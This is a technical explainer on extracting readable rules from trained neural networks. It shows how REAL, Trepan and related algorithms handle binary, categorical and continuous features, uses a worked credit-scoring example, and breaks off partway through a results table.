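# Why rule-extraction algorithms accept different inputs, and what that means for explaining neural networks

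## What is rule extraction, and what is a network's input space?

Rule extraction turns the behaviour of a trained neural network into rules that a person can read. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum on. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Networks often predict well, but their weights are hard to interpret. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, pointed out that a typical network already had hundreds or thousands of weights, that the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, and that a property meaningful to people may exist only as a pattern across many units.

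People want rules mostly for practical reasons. A doctor who has to act on a network's diagnosis will want to know how the network reached it. A scientist may hope that the network has learned a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. Craven lists both reasons, along with the simpler need to explain single decisions. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of the field, adds that rules can reveal inputs that the network gets wrong, and inputs that it gets right in a way its owners would find unethical.

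There is little reason to extract rules from a network if a readable model trained on the same data, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction), predicts just as well. Craven argues that on some problems the network is better. Craven and Shavlik (1996) report in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that, on records of 303 heart patients, their networks classified 84.5% of unseen cases correctly, against 71.0% for C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. Craven chose the test problems in the thesis, including heart disease, because networks did better on them, so the gap doesn't show how networks and trees compare in general.

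### A small credit network

Suppose a lender decides on loans with a network of a single unit. The network receives three facts about each applicant: income, on a scale from 0 to 100; housing, which is own, rent or other; and whether the applicant is employed. It computes

score = 0.05 × income + 1 if the applicant owns a home + 1 if the applicant is employed

and approves the loan when the score is 4 or more. Someone with neither a home nor a job needs an income of 80, because 0.05 × 80 = 4. Either one lowers the bar to 60, and both together lower it to 40.

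Some later calculations also depend on the mix of applicants. For these, we assume that incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that half the applicants own their home, a quarter rent and a quarter fall under "other", that half are employed, and that income, housing status and employment are independent. Under these assumptions, the network approves 40% of applicants.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Income needed | Share approved |
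|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home and is employed | 25% | 40 | 60% |
| Has one of the two | 50% | 60 | 40% |
| Has neither | 25% | 80 | 20% |

Although nobody needs rule extraction for a network this small, the network is a useful example because anyone can check an extracted rule against the truth, which is rarely possible with a large network.

### Surrogates and oracles

The readable model that imitates the network is a *surrogate*. It may be a list of rules or a tree, and it has to work as a predictor in its own right: given an applicant, a person should be able to follow it by hand to an answer. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the choice of a surrogate as a trade-off. With *h* for the network and *g* for a candidate surrogate from some readable class *G*, the task is

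$$\min_{g \in G} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

where *L* measures how far the surrogate departs from the network, *R* measures how complicated the surrogate is, and the number λ sets how much departure one will accept for the sake of simplicity. Few extraction algorithms solve this problem exactly, but all of them face the trade-off. A perfect copy of the network may be too long for anyone to read.

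An algorithm can find out what the network does by using it as an *oracle*, which means submitting an input, called a *query*, and recording the answer. Ordinary learning is limited to the data already collected, and the lender's files contain only people who applied. With queries, the algorithm can test an unemployed homeowner with an income of 59.9, then the same person with an income of 60, and find that the decision flips. Craven and Shavlik value queries because they provide information exactly where the algorithm needs it.

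*Pedagogical* methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, while *decompositional* methods read its weights or internal activations. Applied to the credit network, a decompositional method would start from the numbers 0.05, 1, 1 and 4, whereas a pedagogical method would have to find the bars at 40, 60 and 80 by querying the network. Pedagogical methods work with any kind of predictor, because every predictor produces outputs. Decompositional methods depend on how the model is built, so one designed for three-layer networks may be useless for deeper ones. Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues (2022), in *Hypercube-Based Methods for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, acknowledge that pedagogical methods may lose some precision in exchange for their generality.

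Ciatto and colleagues found 132 extraction methods, of which nearly half are pedagogical. Most apply only to classifiers, which are networks that choose among a fixed set of answers, such as "approve" and "refuse". A smaller group handles regressors, which output a number. The reviewers found runnable software for only 27 of the 132 methods, and only 10 of those 27 were available as a reusable library.

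### Kinds of feature

A *feature* is one of the facts that the network receives, such as income. The *input space* is the set of all inputs the network could receive, which depends on the kinds of feature and their allowed values. For the credit network, it contains every combination of an income between 0 and 100, one of three housing classes and one of two employment states. This input space is infinite because income can take any value in its range. If the lender recorded only whether income was at least 60, there would be 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 inputs. The difference matters because, as Craven notes, when all the features and outputs have finitely many values, a finite set of if-then rules can always describe the network exactly, if necessary by listing every case.

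Ciatto and colleagues classify the features of tabular data as binary, discrete or continuous, and divide discrete features by whether their values are ordered.

| Kind of feature | Allowed values | Example | What one can do with the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Two | Employed: yes, no | Infer one value from the absence of the other |
| Categorical | A finite set without order | Housing: own, rent, other | List them; test whether two are equal |
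| Ordinal | A finite set with an order | Schooling: primary, secondary, university | List them; ask which of two is higher |
| Continuous | Any real number in a range | Income: 0 to 100 | Ask which is higher; measure how far apart two are |

This report adds the last column to the review's scheme, and most of the later discussion of the algorithms depends on it. Ordinal features differ from continuous ones because their values have an order but no defined distance between them. For example, university comes after secondary school, but the order alone doesn't determine how far after. The review's 132 methods include some for images, text and graphs, which raise their own difficulties, but the great majority work on tables with continuous or discrete features.

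A network computes with numbers, so somebody has to turn "rent" into a number before training starts. Writing own, rent and other as 1, 2 and 3 would introduce an order that the categories do not have. The usual solution is *one-hot coding*, which replaces a categorical feature by one binary column per value, exactly one of which is 1. An owner becomes (1, 0, 0), a tenant (0, 1, 0) and anyone else (0, 0, 1). The credit network therefore receives five numbers for its three features, and an employed owner with an income of 45 arrives as

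(45, 1, 0, 0, 1)

with a score of 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25, enough for approval. One-hot coding is a special case of *binarisation*, the conversion of any feature into one or more binary columns. Income, too, could become a set of yes-or-no columns, such as "at least 40" and "at least 60".

The three binary columns allow eight patterns, but only three describe a possible applicant. The formula will still produce a score for an applicant coded as both owning and renting, or as having none of the three types of housing. An algorithm that generates its own queries can include these impossible cases unless its design prevents it.

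### Three ways to state a condition

The smallest part of a rule is a *literal*, a single condition such as "employed" or "income is at least 60". Literals combine most simply into a *conjunctive rule*, which applies when all of them are true:

if income is at least 60 and the applicant is employed, approve.

This rule is correct for the credit network but covers only some of the approvals. A complete set needs four conjunctive rules: income of at least 80; income of at least 60 and own; income of at least 60 and employed; income of at least 40, own and employed. Anyone who meets none of these rules is refused.

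An *m-of-n rule* applies when at least *m* of its *n* literals are true. It is shorthand for a whole group of conjunctive rules, and Craven argues that it often makes a description much shorter and easier to grasp. The credit network is a good case for him, because a single rule reproduces it completely:

if at least 3 of {income at least 40, income at least 60, income at least 80, own, employed} are true, approve.

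An income of 85 satisfies three literals by itself. An income of 65 satisfies two, so either a home or a job is needed for the third. An income of 45 satisfies only one, so both are needed. Some readers may find this clearer than the four separate rules, but others may not, since the counting takes a moment to follow.

A *hypercube* is a box in the input space with sides parallel to the axes, and one interval per feature describes it. (The sides may differ in length, so the name is a loose one.) Sabbatini and colleagues give the general form of such a rule as "if the input lies in box *H*, the output is *f*", where *f* can be a constant or a simple formula in the features. For example:

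if income is from 80 to 100, own from 0 to 1 and employed from 0 to 1, approve.

The intervals from 0 to 1 cover both possible values, so they exclude nobody. Boxes also work for numerical outputs. For example, employed owners with incomes from 40 to 60 have credit scores from 4 to 5, and a rule can summarise the scores in that box with the constant 4.5.

### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is the degree to which the surrogate's outputs agree with the network's. For a classifier it is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. Over *N* inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

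$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i) = h(x_i)\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. When the output is a number, exact agreement is too much to ask, and the usual measure is the mean absolute difference, for which lower is better:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\,g(x_i) - h(x_i)\,|$$

The constant 4.5 in the box above is off by 0.25 on average. *Accuracy* uses the first formula with the correct answer $y_i$ in place of $h(x_i)$.

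The crude surrogate "approve if income is at least 60" disagrees with the credit network about employed owners with incomes between 40 and 60 (5% of applicants) and people with neither home nor job who have incomes between 60 and 80 (another 5%), so its fidelity is 90%. If the applicants who would repay are exactly those with incomes of at least 60, the rule is right about all applicants and the network is right about only 90% of them, but the rule's fidelity is still 90%. The rule would then be a better lending policy than the network, but it would still be an imperfect description of the network.

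Fidelity can also be higher than accuracy. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease experiment, the extracted trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of unseen patients and correctly diagnosed 81.8%, slightly below the networks' 84.5%.

High fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate keeps the accuracy that made the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs. Matches were measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The formula scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the real costs. The network itself scored 0.87 against the real costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to those costs scored 0.78, so the surrogate predicted costs less accurately than an equally simple model made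 without the network. This is one data set, and a formula instead of rules, but any surrogate can miss the small part of a network's behaviour that made the network more accurate than simpler models. That is a serious problem for someone who hopes to learn about insurance costs from the surrogate, but not for someone who wants to know how the network behaves.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are counted. If no applicant had an income between 40 and 80, the crude rule would agree with the credit network for every applicant. Vidal and Ferry therefore distinguish surrogates that match the network on a finite sample from those that match it on every input in the space. Most surrogates match only on a sample, but the 3-of-5 rule matches on every input.

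A surrogate can agree with the network on every input that occurs and still rely on different features. Suppose that all the owners were employed and all the tenants unemployed, with nobody in the third class. A surrogate could then ignore employment, approve owners from an income of 40 and everyone else from 80, and never disagree with the network about an actual applicant. But it would be wrong about an owner who later lost their job. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly reports that when an open language model stood in for a closed one, matching predictions did not imply that the two models depended on the same parts of the input.

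### Five algorithms and their inputs

CART, the oldest of the five algorithms, dates from 1984. It is an ordinary decision-tree learner that becomes an extraction method when it learns from the network's answers. Craven and Shavlik (1994) introduced REAL, short for "rule extraction as learning", in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*. Earlier extraction methods had searched through possible rules, of which there are 3ⁿ for *n* binary features, or about 3.5 billion for twenty features. The same researchers published Trepan, which builds trees, in 1996. Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen (2006) introduced Iter in *ITER*, when few methods could handle numerical outputs. Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini (2021) extended Iter in *GridEx* to get shorter rule lists with higher fidelity.

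All five algorithms can work from the network's outputs alone, so the way the network is built should not restrict which inputs they accept. Yet REAL takes yes-or-no features, Iter and GridEx take continuous ones, and Trepan and CART accept mixtures. The restriction must come from a step in the algorithm that assumes something about a feature's values. The step may assume that there are only two values, so that ruling out one leaves the other, or that there is a finite list of values to run through. It may need the values to have an order, so that "at least 60" has a meaning, or a distance between them, so that a box can grow by a set amount. Which of these does each algorithm need, and for which operation?

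## Why does REAL need yes-or-no features?

REAL builds a rule by starting from a single example and removing conditions one at a time, for as long as the network's answer stays the same. When a feature has two values, removing its condition means the rule now allows the other value as well. A number has no single "other value", so the same step produces rules that are almost useless. Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Untying Black Boxes with Clustering-Based Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, therefore describe REAL as a method for classifiers with binary inputs and say it can handle other features only after they are converted to binary ones. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that most methods expect yes-or-no or categorical inputs, so users typically have to cut continuous ones into ranges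 first.

### Learning rules instead of searching for them

The methods before REAL mostly proposed rules and tested them. Craven describes one of the first, a method for binary features that Saito and Nakano published in 1988. It tested short rules against the network first, then longer ones. Because the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of features, Saito and Nakano capped the number of literals in a rule and skipped any combination of literals that did not occur in the training data. The cap keeps the search manageable, but if only long rules can describe a network's behaviour, the search stops before reaching them.

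Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as a learning problem, with the network as the oracle that labels the examples. REAL repeats the following steps:

1. Take an input and query the network for its class.
2. If an existing rule for that class already covers the input, take another one.
3. Otherwise, write the input as a conjunctive rule with one literal for every feature. This rule covers that input and nothing else.
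4. Remove one literal. If the network gives the same class to every input that the shorter rule covers, keep the shorter rule. If not, put the literal back. Do this for each literal in turn.
5. Add the finished rule to the list and start again.

REAL's loop can stop once new inputs no longer lead to new rules. Older searches start from short rules that usually cover too many inputs, and add literals until one is true of the network. REAL starts from a long rule and shortens it. The long rule has to be true because it describes one input whose class is known.

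### Four rules for the credit network

REAL can't take income as a number, so suppose the lender replaces it with three yes-or-no features: whether income is at least 40, at least 60 and at least 80. Housing becomes "own" or "not own". A network that adds 1 for each "yes" among the five features, and approves at a total of 3 or more, makes exactly the same decisions as the original.

Take an employed owner with an income of 65. The network approves this applicant, so the first version of the rule is:

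if income is at least 40, at least 60 and not at least 80, and the applicant owns a home and is employed, approve.

REAL now tries to remove each literal.

| Literal removed | Who the shorter rule covers | What the network does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at least 80 | Employed owners with incomes of 60 or more | Approves all of them | Literal stays out |
| At least 60 | Employed owners with incomes of 40 or more | Approves all of them | Literal stays out |
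| At least 40 | All employed owners | Refuses those with incomes below 40 | Literal goes back |
| Own | Employed people with incomes of 40 or more | Refuses non-owners with incomes below 60 | Literal goes back |
| Employed | Owners with incomes of 40 or more | Refuses unemployed owners with incomes below 60 | Literal goes back |

This leaves "at least 40, own and employed", one of four conjunctive rules that together describe the network completely. The other three come from different applicants. An employed tenant with an income of 65 gives "at least 60 and employed", an unemployed owner with the same income gives "at least 60 and own", and an unemployed tenant with an income of 85 gives "at least 80".

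Each rule took five checks, one per literal, so the whole list took 20. An exhaustive search would have considered 243 conjunctive rules, although a sensible search would skip many of them. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik found REAL more efficient than conventional search-based methods. Extracting rules more efficiently doesn't make the resulting list any shorter or easier to read.

The order in which REAL tries to remove literals affects the final rule. If it had tried "own" first for the employed owner, it would have dropped that literal, because the network approves every employed person with an income between 60 and 80, and ended with "at least 60 and employed". If it had tried "employed" first, it would have ended with "at least 60 and own". All of these rules are correct, but a reader who sees only one might conclude that home ownership matters for this applicant and employment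 doesn't, or the reverse, when the difference comes from the arbitrary order of removal.

The coding also allows patterns that no real applicant can have. An income of at least 80 is always at least 60 too, for example, so only 16 of the 32 patterns of five yes-or-no answers can describe a real applicant. If the check in step 4 also counted impossible applicants, such as one whose income is at least 80 but not at least 40, REAL would end with "at least 40, at least 60 and at least 80" instead of "at least 80", which means the same thing and is shorter.

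### Extending the method to m-of-n rules

Craven and Shavlik also give an algorithm for m-of-n rules. A conjunctive rule with three literals is the same as a 3-of-3 rule. In this form, the rule can also be generalised by adding a literal without raising the number that must be true.

The rule "at least 40, own and employed" becomes

if at least 3 of {income at least 40, own, employed} are true, approve.

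Adding "income at least 60" to the list extends the rule to people with an income of 60 or more who have either a home or a job. This is safe because the network approves all of them. Adding "income at least 80" extends the rule to everyone with an income of 80 or more, which is also safe. These two checks replace three further conjunctive rules and produce the 3-of-5 rule, which describes the network completely.

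The starting point also matters. The rule "at least 80" is a 1-of-1 rule, so any literal added to its list would be enough for approval by itself. The network does not approve people merely for being employed or having an income of 60, so this rule can't grow.

### Does REAL look at the weights?

Most of the difficulty is in the check in step 4. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) covers several kinds of question that a learner might put to an oracle, including *membership queries*, which ask whether one particular input belongs to a class, and *subset queries*, which ask whether everything in a given set does. Running the network on an input answers a membership query directly, but step 4 requires the answer to a subset query.

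With binary features, one can always replace a subset query with a finite number of membership queries, one for each input the rule covers. A rule that leaves *k* independent features free covers 2ᵏ inputs, which is manageable for the credit network but exceeds a billion when *k* is 30. Testing a random sample takes fewer queries but is less reliable. If the network disagrees with a rule on 1% of the inputs the rule covers, 100 random queries will miss every exception about 37% of the time.

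Saito and Nakano used two queries to test each rule, and Craven explains how that can go wrong. Suppose a network approves when A is true and B, C and D are all false, but the search allows only two negative literals per rule. The candidate is "A, not B, not C". The first query sets A to true and everything else to false, and the network approves. The second query sets B and C to true as well, and the network refuses. The candidate passes, although the network would refuse an input that fits the rule but has D set to true.

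The alternative to querying the network is to use its weights. Craven credits Gallant with a test that fixes the features named in the rule, lets every other feature take any of its allowed values, and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could produce. For the recoded credit network, the rule "at least 40, own and employed" guarantees a total between 3 and 5, so approval is certain and no queries are needed. Gallant's test never accepts a false rule, but it can reject a true one because it treats the units in a hidden layer as if they varied independently, when they depend on the same inputs.

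Thrun's *validity-interval analysis*, described in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, is a stronger version. It assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction. To prove that a set of inputs always leads to approval, it sets the output to the range that means refusal, then narrows the range of every unit, working both forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. It narrows each range by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If any unit has no possible value left, no input in the set can lead to refusal, and the rule is proved. The backward pass lets Thrun's method confirm rules that Gallant's misses, but the method still misses some because it analyses the layers of weights separately.

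These tests are incomplete because checking a rule for every input can be hard. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a conjunctive or m-of-n rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete, both for networks of yes-or-no units and for networks of ReLU units, which output their sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. One counterexample is enough to refute a rule, but nobody knows a method that quickly confirms true rules for every network, and such a method would prove that P = NP. For ReLU networks, Wurm shows how to build a network whose output reaches 1 only if its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast rule checker would also quickly solve the hard problem of deciding whether such formulas have solutions. This is a worst-case result,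 and checking a single unit like the credit network is easy.

How to classify REAL depends on how its check works. Sabbatini and Calegari call it pedagogical. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list the 1994 paper twice, once as pedagogical and once as *eclectic*, their term for methods that examine the inside of the network but still extract rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. Thrun wrote that Craven and Shavlik's procedure could be combined with validity-interval analysis, which is one way to make it eclectic. REAL's loop needs only a yes or no from the check, however the check arrives at it. If the check uses only queries, REAL is pedagogical and works on any classifier, whereas a proof based on weights adds certainty but limits REAL to networks that the proof method can handle.

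REAL needs binary features because of the way it generalises. Neither kind of check requires them. Going through every input requires each feature to have a finite list of values, which categorical features also have, and validity-interval analysis works with continuous ranges.

### Why a number has to be widened

Suppose REAL received income as a number. Its first rule for the employed owner would be "income is 65, own and employed". Removing "income is 65" would extend the rule to all employed owners, including those with incomes below 40, whom the network refuses. REAL would therefore have to keep the literal, and the rule would apply only to people with an income of exactly 65. An employed owner with an income of 65.1 would need another rule, and the list of rules would never be complete.

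A categorical feature is an intermediate case. Removing "housing is own" has a clear meaning, since the rule then allows own, rent and other. But if a network applied the same standard to owners and tenants and a stricter one to everyone else, the natural condition would be "own or rent", which REAL can't produce by removing a literal. One-hot coding solves this, because "not other" becomes a literal of its own.

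For a numeric feature, the useful step is to replace "income is 65" with an interval and widen it. The algorithm must then decide which direction to widen in, how far to go at each step, and when to stop, whereas removing a literal requires none of these decisions. If it lowers the bottom of the interval in steps of 10, it gets to 55 and then 45, fails at 35, and ends with "at least 45", which leaves out employed owners with incomes between 40 and 45. Steps of 1 would find the true threshold of 40 but would take 26 checks, including the one that fails. Queries alone also can't prove that the rule holds across any of these intervals, because each interval contains infinitely many incomes.

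Thrun's method handles continuous features such as income by starting with a single input, which it treats as a box of zero size, and enlarging the box in small steps. After each step, validity-interval analysis tests whether the whole box still belongs to one class. In the original credit network, an employed owner with an income between 35 and 100 has a score between 3.75 and 7. Approval requires a score of at least 4, so refusal is possible and the test fails. The backward pass traces the failure to incomes below 40, because only those can give a score below 4.

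Thrun tried the method on a five-jointed robot arm mounted on a table. He trained a network on 8,192 examples to calculate the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles, then extracted rules for which combinations of angles were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. Some of the rules were very general. From one starting position, the method produced the rule that the arm is safe if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. A rule can set a minimum and a maximum for each of the five angles, but the method had removed eight of these ten bounds, leaving a rule that covered 17.1% of all joint positions.

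Covering the rest was much harder. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the joint positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. The border between safe and unsafe positions is curved, while boxes have flat sides, so the method needs ever smaller boxes to fill the space near the border. Thrun notes that no finite number of boxes would fill it completely. Each time the method enlarges a box, it must also run several rounds of linear programming, which can be slow.

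REAL avoids these problems by accepting only yes-or-no features, which have no ranges to widen. For discrete features, Thrun instead searched through possible rules from short to long. Craven pointed out that Thrun had not described how to explore rules when a problem has both discrete and real-valued features, as the original credit network does with employment and income.

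## How does Trepan handle features of mixed kinds?

Trepan accepts mixed features because it turns each of them into yes-or-no tests while it builds the surrogate, whereas with REAL, someone must do this to the data beforehand. The surrogate is a decision tree. Each internal node holds a test, such as "income is at least 60", that sends an input down one of two branches, and each leaf gives an answer. Different nodes can test different features, such as income and housing.

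Craven's experience with REAL led him to trees. As a list of rules grows, it becomes harder to find inputs that no rule covers yet. A tree gives an answer for every input, even when it consists of a single leaf, so the algorithm only has to look for leaves that give poor answers. Trepan also drops REAL's check on whole sets of inputs and queries the network only about single inputs. Craven's reasons are that these queries take less computation, they work with almost any model, and the available methods for checking whole sets may confirm only very narrow rules. As a result, Trepan never proves that a leaf is right about every input that reaches it.

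### Growing the tree

Trepan works as follows:

1. Query the network about every training example, and use its answers in place of the recorded ones.
2. Start with a single leaf that gives the most common answer.
3. Pick the leaf where the tree has the most to gain.
4. If too few training examples reach that leaf, generate more inputs that would reach it and query the network about them.
5. Replace the leaf with the test that best separates the network's answers, and put a new leaf at the end of each branch.
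6. Return to step 3, unless the tree has reached its size limit or no leaf needs further work.

For step 3, Trepan gives each leaf *N* the score

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf agrees with the network. The product is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. A leaf that receives 2% of applicants and is wrong about half of them scores 0.01. A leaf that receives 40% and is wrong about an eighth of them scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it first. Because the tree grows by one test at a time, the user can choose almost any size for it.

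Step 4 addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learners, which have less data at each level down the tree. After four even splits, 300 patients are reduced to about 19 per node, too few to choose a good test. Trepan adds artificial inputs to bring the sample up to a fixed minimum, which was 1,000 in the 1996 paper and 10,000 in Craven's thesis. With only 303 heart patients, more than 97% of the inputs behind each test in the thesis were artificial, so the choice of test depends heavily on how Trepan generates them.

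Trepan leaves a leaf alone once it is confident that nearly all the inputs there get the same answer from the network. If every input so far has had the same answer, the number it needs to see is

$$\frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and *z* is a number from the normal distribution that depends on the required confidence. With the 1996 paper's settings (at most 5% exceptions, 95% confidence), *z* is 1.645 and the formula gives 52 inputs. The confidence applies to inputs as Trepan generates them, which may not resemble real ones.

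The second stopping rule limits the tree's size to 15 tests in the paper and 31 in the thesis. In the thesis, Craven also set aside a tenth of the training data and kept whichever version of the growing tree had the highest fidelity on that data. Finally, Trepan merges any branches whose leaves all give the same answer, which makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

### Where the kind of feature matters

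The kind of feature affects only two operations: forming a test and generating an input.

| Kind of feature | Test in the tree | How Trepan picks a value for a generated input |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Employed? | By how often each value occurs in the training data |
| Categorical | Housing = own? Housing = rent? Housing = other? | By how often each value occurs in the training data |
| Continuous | Income at least 60? | From a smooth curve fitted to the training values |

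For a continuous feature, Trepan sorts the values among the training examples at the node and considers the midpoint between two neighbouring values as a threshold if the network classifies their examples differently. If the network rejects an employed owner with an income of 38 and approves the next one, at 41, the candidate threshold is 39.5. Trepan doesn't query the network about incomes in between to find the exact cutoff of 40. The values must have an order, but Trepan uses the distances between them only to place the midpoint.

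Trepan does not treat ordinal features separately. The heart-disease data include the number of major blood vessels visible under X-ray (0 to 3) and the slope of one part of the heart trace (upsloping, flat or downsloping). Craven treated both as categorical, so the tree he prints contains tests such as "vessels = 0", which do not use the order of the values.

### Searching for m-of-n tests

A test in a Trepan tree can combine several literals in an m-of-n expression. The search for one adapts ID2-of-3, a tree learner by Murphy and Pazzani that learns directly from data. It starts with the best test on a single feature and adds literals in one of two ways:

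- It keeps *m* the same, which makes the test easier to pass. "At least 2 of {own, employed}" becomes "at least 2 of {own, employed, income at least 60}".
- It raises *m* by one, which makes the test harder to pass. "At least 2 of {own, employed}" becomes "at least 3 of {own, employed, income at least 60}".

The literals in an m-of-n test can come from features of different kinds. One of Craven's networks controlled lifts in a simulated building. An input passes the first test in its tree if at least one of three conditions is true: the lift's position and direction match one of six listed values (categorical), a number describing how close the other lifts are to the tenth floor is above 0.15 (continuous), or the lift is at the highest floor where someone is waiting (binary). An m-of-n test can also group categories, as in "at least 1 of {own, rent}", the condition that REAL couldn't reach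 by removing a literal.

In the thesis, Trepan compares tests by *information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer, measured in bits. The credit network approves 40% of applicants, so the uncertainty starts at 0.97 bits, all of which a perfect test would remove.

Suppose the lender recodes income as three yes-or-no features and has enough past applicants that Trepan needs no artificial ones for the first test. Trepan can then reach the 3-of-5 rule, which reproduces the network exactly:

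| Test | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Income at least 60 | 0.51 |
| At least 1 of {at least 40, at least 60} | 0.42 |
| At least 2 of {at least 40, at least 60, own} | 0.61 |
| At least 3 of {at least 40, at least 60, own, employed} | 0.72 |
| At least 3 of {at least 40, at least 60, at least 80, own, employed} | 0.97 |

The second test is worse than the first. The search in the 1996 paper accepts only improvements, so it would stop at "income at least 60". The version in the thesis keeps the two best candidates at each stage, so it can still extend the weaker test.

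Long searches can also fit chance patterns in the sample. To limit this, Trepan keeps an added literal only if it makes a statistically significant change to which inputs pass. Once the expression is finished, Trepan deletes any literal that can be removed without reducing information gain.

### Why raw income gives a different tree

Trepan would not build the 3-of-5 rule if it received income as a number. In Craven's thesis, Trepan cannot use two literals in the same test if one implies the other, and an income of at least 80 is always at least 60. The 3-of-5 rule needs these overlapping literals so that a higher income counts for more by satisfying more of them.

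Trepan can still describe the network exactly, with three tests instead of one. For the assumed mix of applicants, the best first test is "income at least 60", and none of the additions Trepan allows improves it. The rest of the tree is:

- Below 60, approve if at least 3 of {income at least 40, own, employed} are true.
- From 60 upwards, approve if at least 1 of {income at least 80, own, employed} is true.

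The search finds the first of these lower tests by raising *m* each time it adds a condition, and the second by leaving *m* at 1. The top test alone is the crude rule with 90% fidelity, and each lower test adds 5 percentage points. With real data, the thresholds would be slightly above or below 40, 60 and 80, so the copy would be close but not perfect.

The program may not always have enforced the rule against implied literals. Craven prints a tree for a network that predicts exchange rates, and one of its tests contains both "below 0.39" and "below 0.16" for the same feature, although the second implies the first.

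Another restriction is that a feature may appear in only one m-of-n test on any path from the top of the tree to a leaf. (Income can appear at the top of the tree above because that test has a single literal.) The restriction is mainly there to make generating inputs easier. To produce an applicant who reaches a given leaf, Trepan must satisfy every test on the way down. If two m-of-n tests share features, a value that helps with one may rule out the other, and finding values that satisfy both can be as hard as the hardest logic puzzles of this type. If the tests share no features, Trepan can satisfy each one separately. Craven adds that the restriction helps readers, who don't have to work out how several complicated tests on the same feature interact.

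### Generating realistic inputs

Trepan generates applicants meant to resemble those in the training data, although picking every value with equal probability would be simplest. A small tree usually can't match the network everywhere, so it should match best where real inputs occur.

For binary and categorical features, Trepan uses frequencies. If half the applicants own a home, about half the generated ones will too. For continuous features, it uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve over each training value and draws from the average of these curves. The width of each curve is 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of training values. With 400 applicants, the width is 0.05 in the feature's own units. If income is measured from 0 to 100, the generated incomes will be almost identical to the recorded ones. If it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same width equals 5 points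 on the original scale. Unlike the threshold tests, this step depends on distance, so rescaling a feature changes the inputs that Trepan generates.

Trepan picks each feature's value separately. This works for the credit network because its features are independent by assumption, but features in real data rarely are. If owners tend to be richer than tenants, Trepan will generate too many poor owners and rich tenants.

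The way the data are coded can also create dependencies. If Trepan receives housing as one categorical feature, every generated applicant has exactly one type of housing. If it receives housing as three one-hot columns and treats them as unrelated binary features, about 53% of the generated applicants have a housing code that no real applicant can have. Recoding income as three yes-or-no features causes the same problem for 28% of generated applicants.

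Craven partly remedies this by re-estimating the distributions further down the tree. Below a test on housing, Trepan can estimate the distribution of incomes from owners alone and draw the incomes of the owners it generates from that distribution. But fewer training examples reach the lower nodes, so the new estimates are less reliable. Trepan therefore uses them only if the examples at the node differ significantly from those used for its existing estimates. It compares discrete features with a chi-squared test and continuous ones with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This remedy can capture a dependency only if the tree has already tested one of the features involved.

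M-of-n tests also distort the sample of inputs that Trepan generates. To generate an applicant with an income of at least 60 who passes "at least 1 of {income at least 80, own, employed}", Trepan chooses a literal at random, with likelier literals chosen more often, and makes it true. It then fills in the remaining values from their usual distributions. This procedure favours inputs that satisfy more literals than the test requires, although Craven describes the result as a draw from the distribution of inputs that satisfy the test. All three literals are true for one in seven of the real applicants in this group, but for one in four of the generated ones.

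Users who have another source of inputs can avoid generating them feature by feature. Trepan doesn't need correct answers for its queries, so the data can be unlabelled. Craven mentions unclassified DNA sequences, saved readings from a robot's sensors, and simulators as possible sources.

### How well the trees matched the networks

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four classification problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The data sets ranged from 303 to 20,000 examples. They compared Trepan with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which learned from the data without the network. They divided each data set into ten parts, or four for protein coding, and tested on each part in turn after training on the others.

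| Problem | Trepan fidelity | Trepan accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
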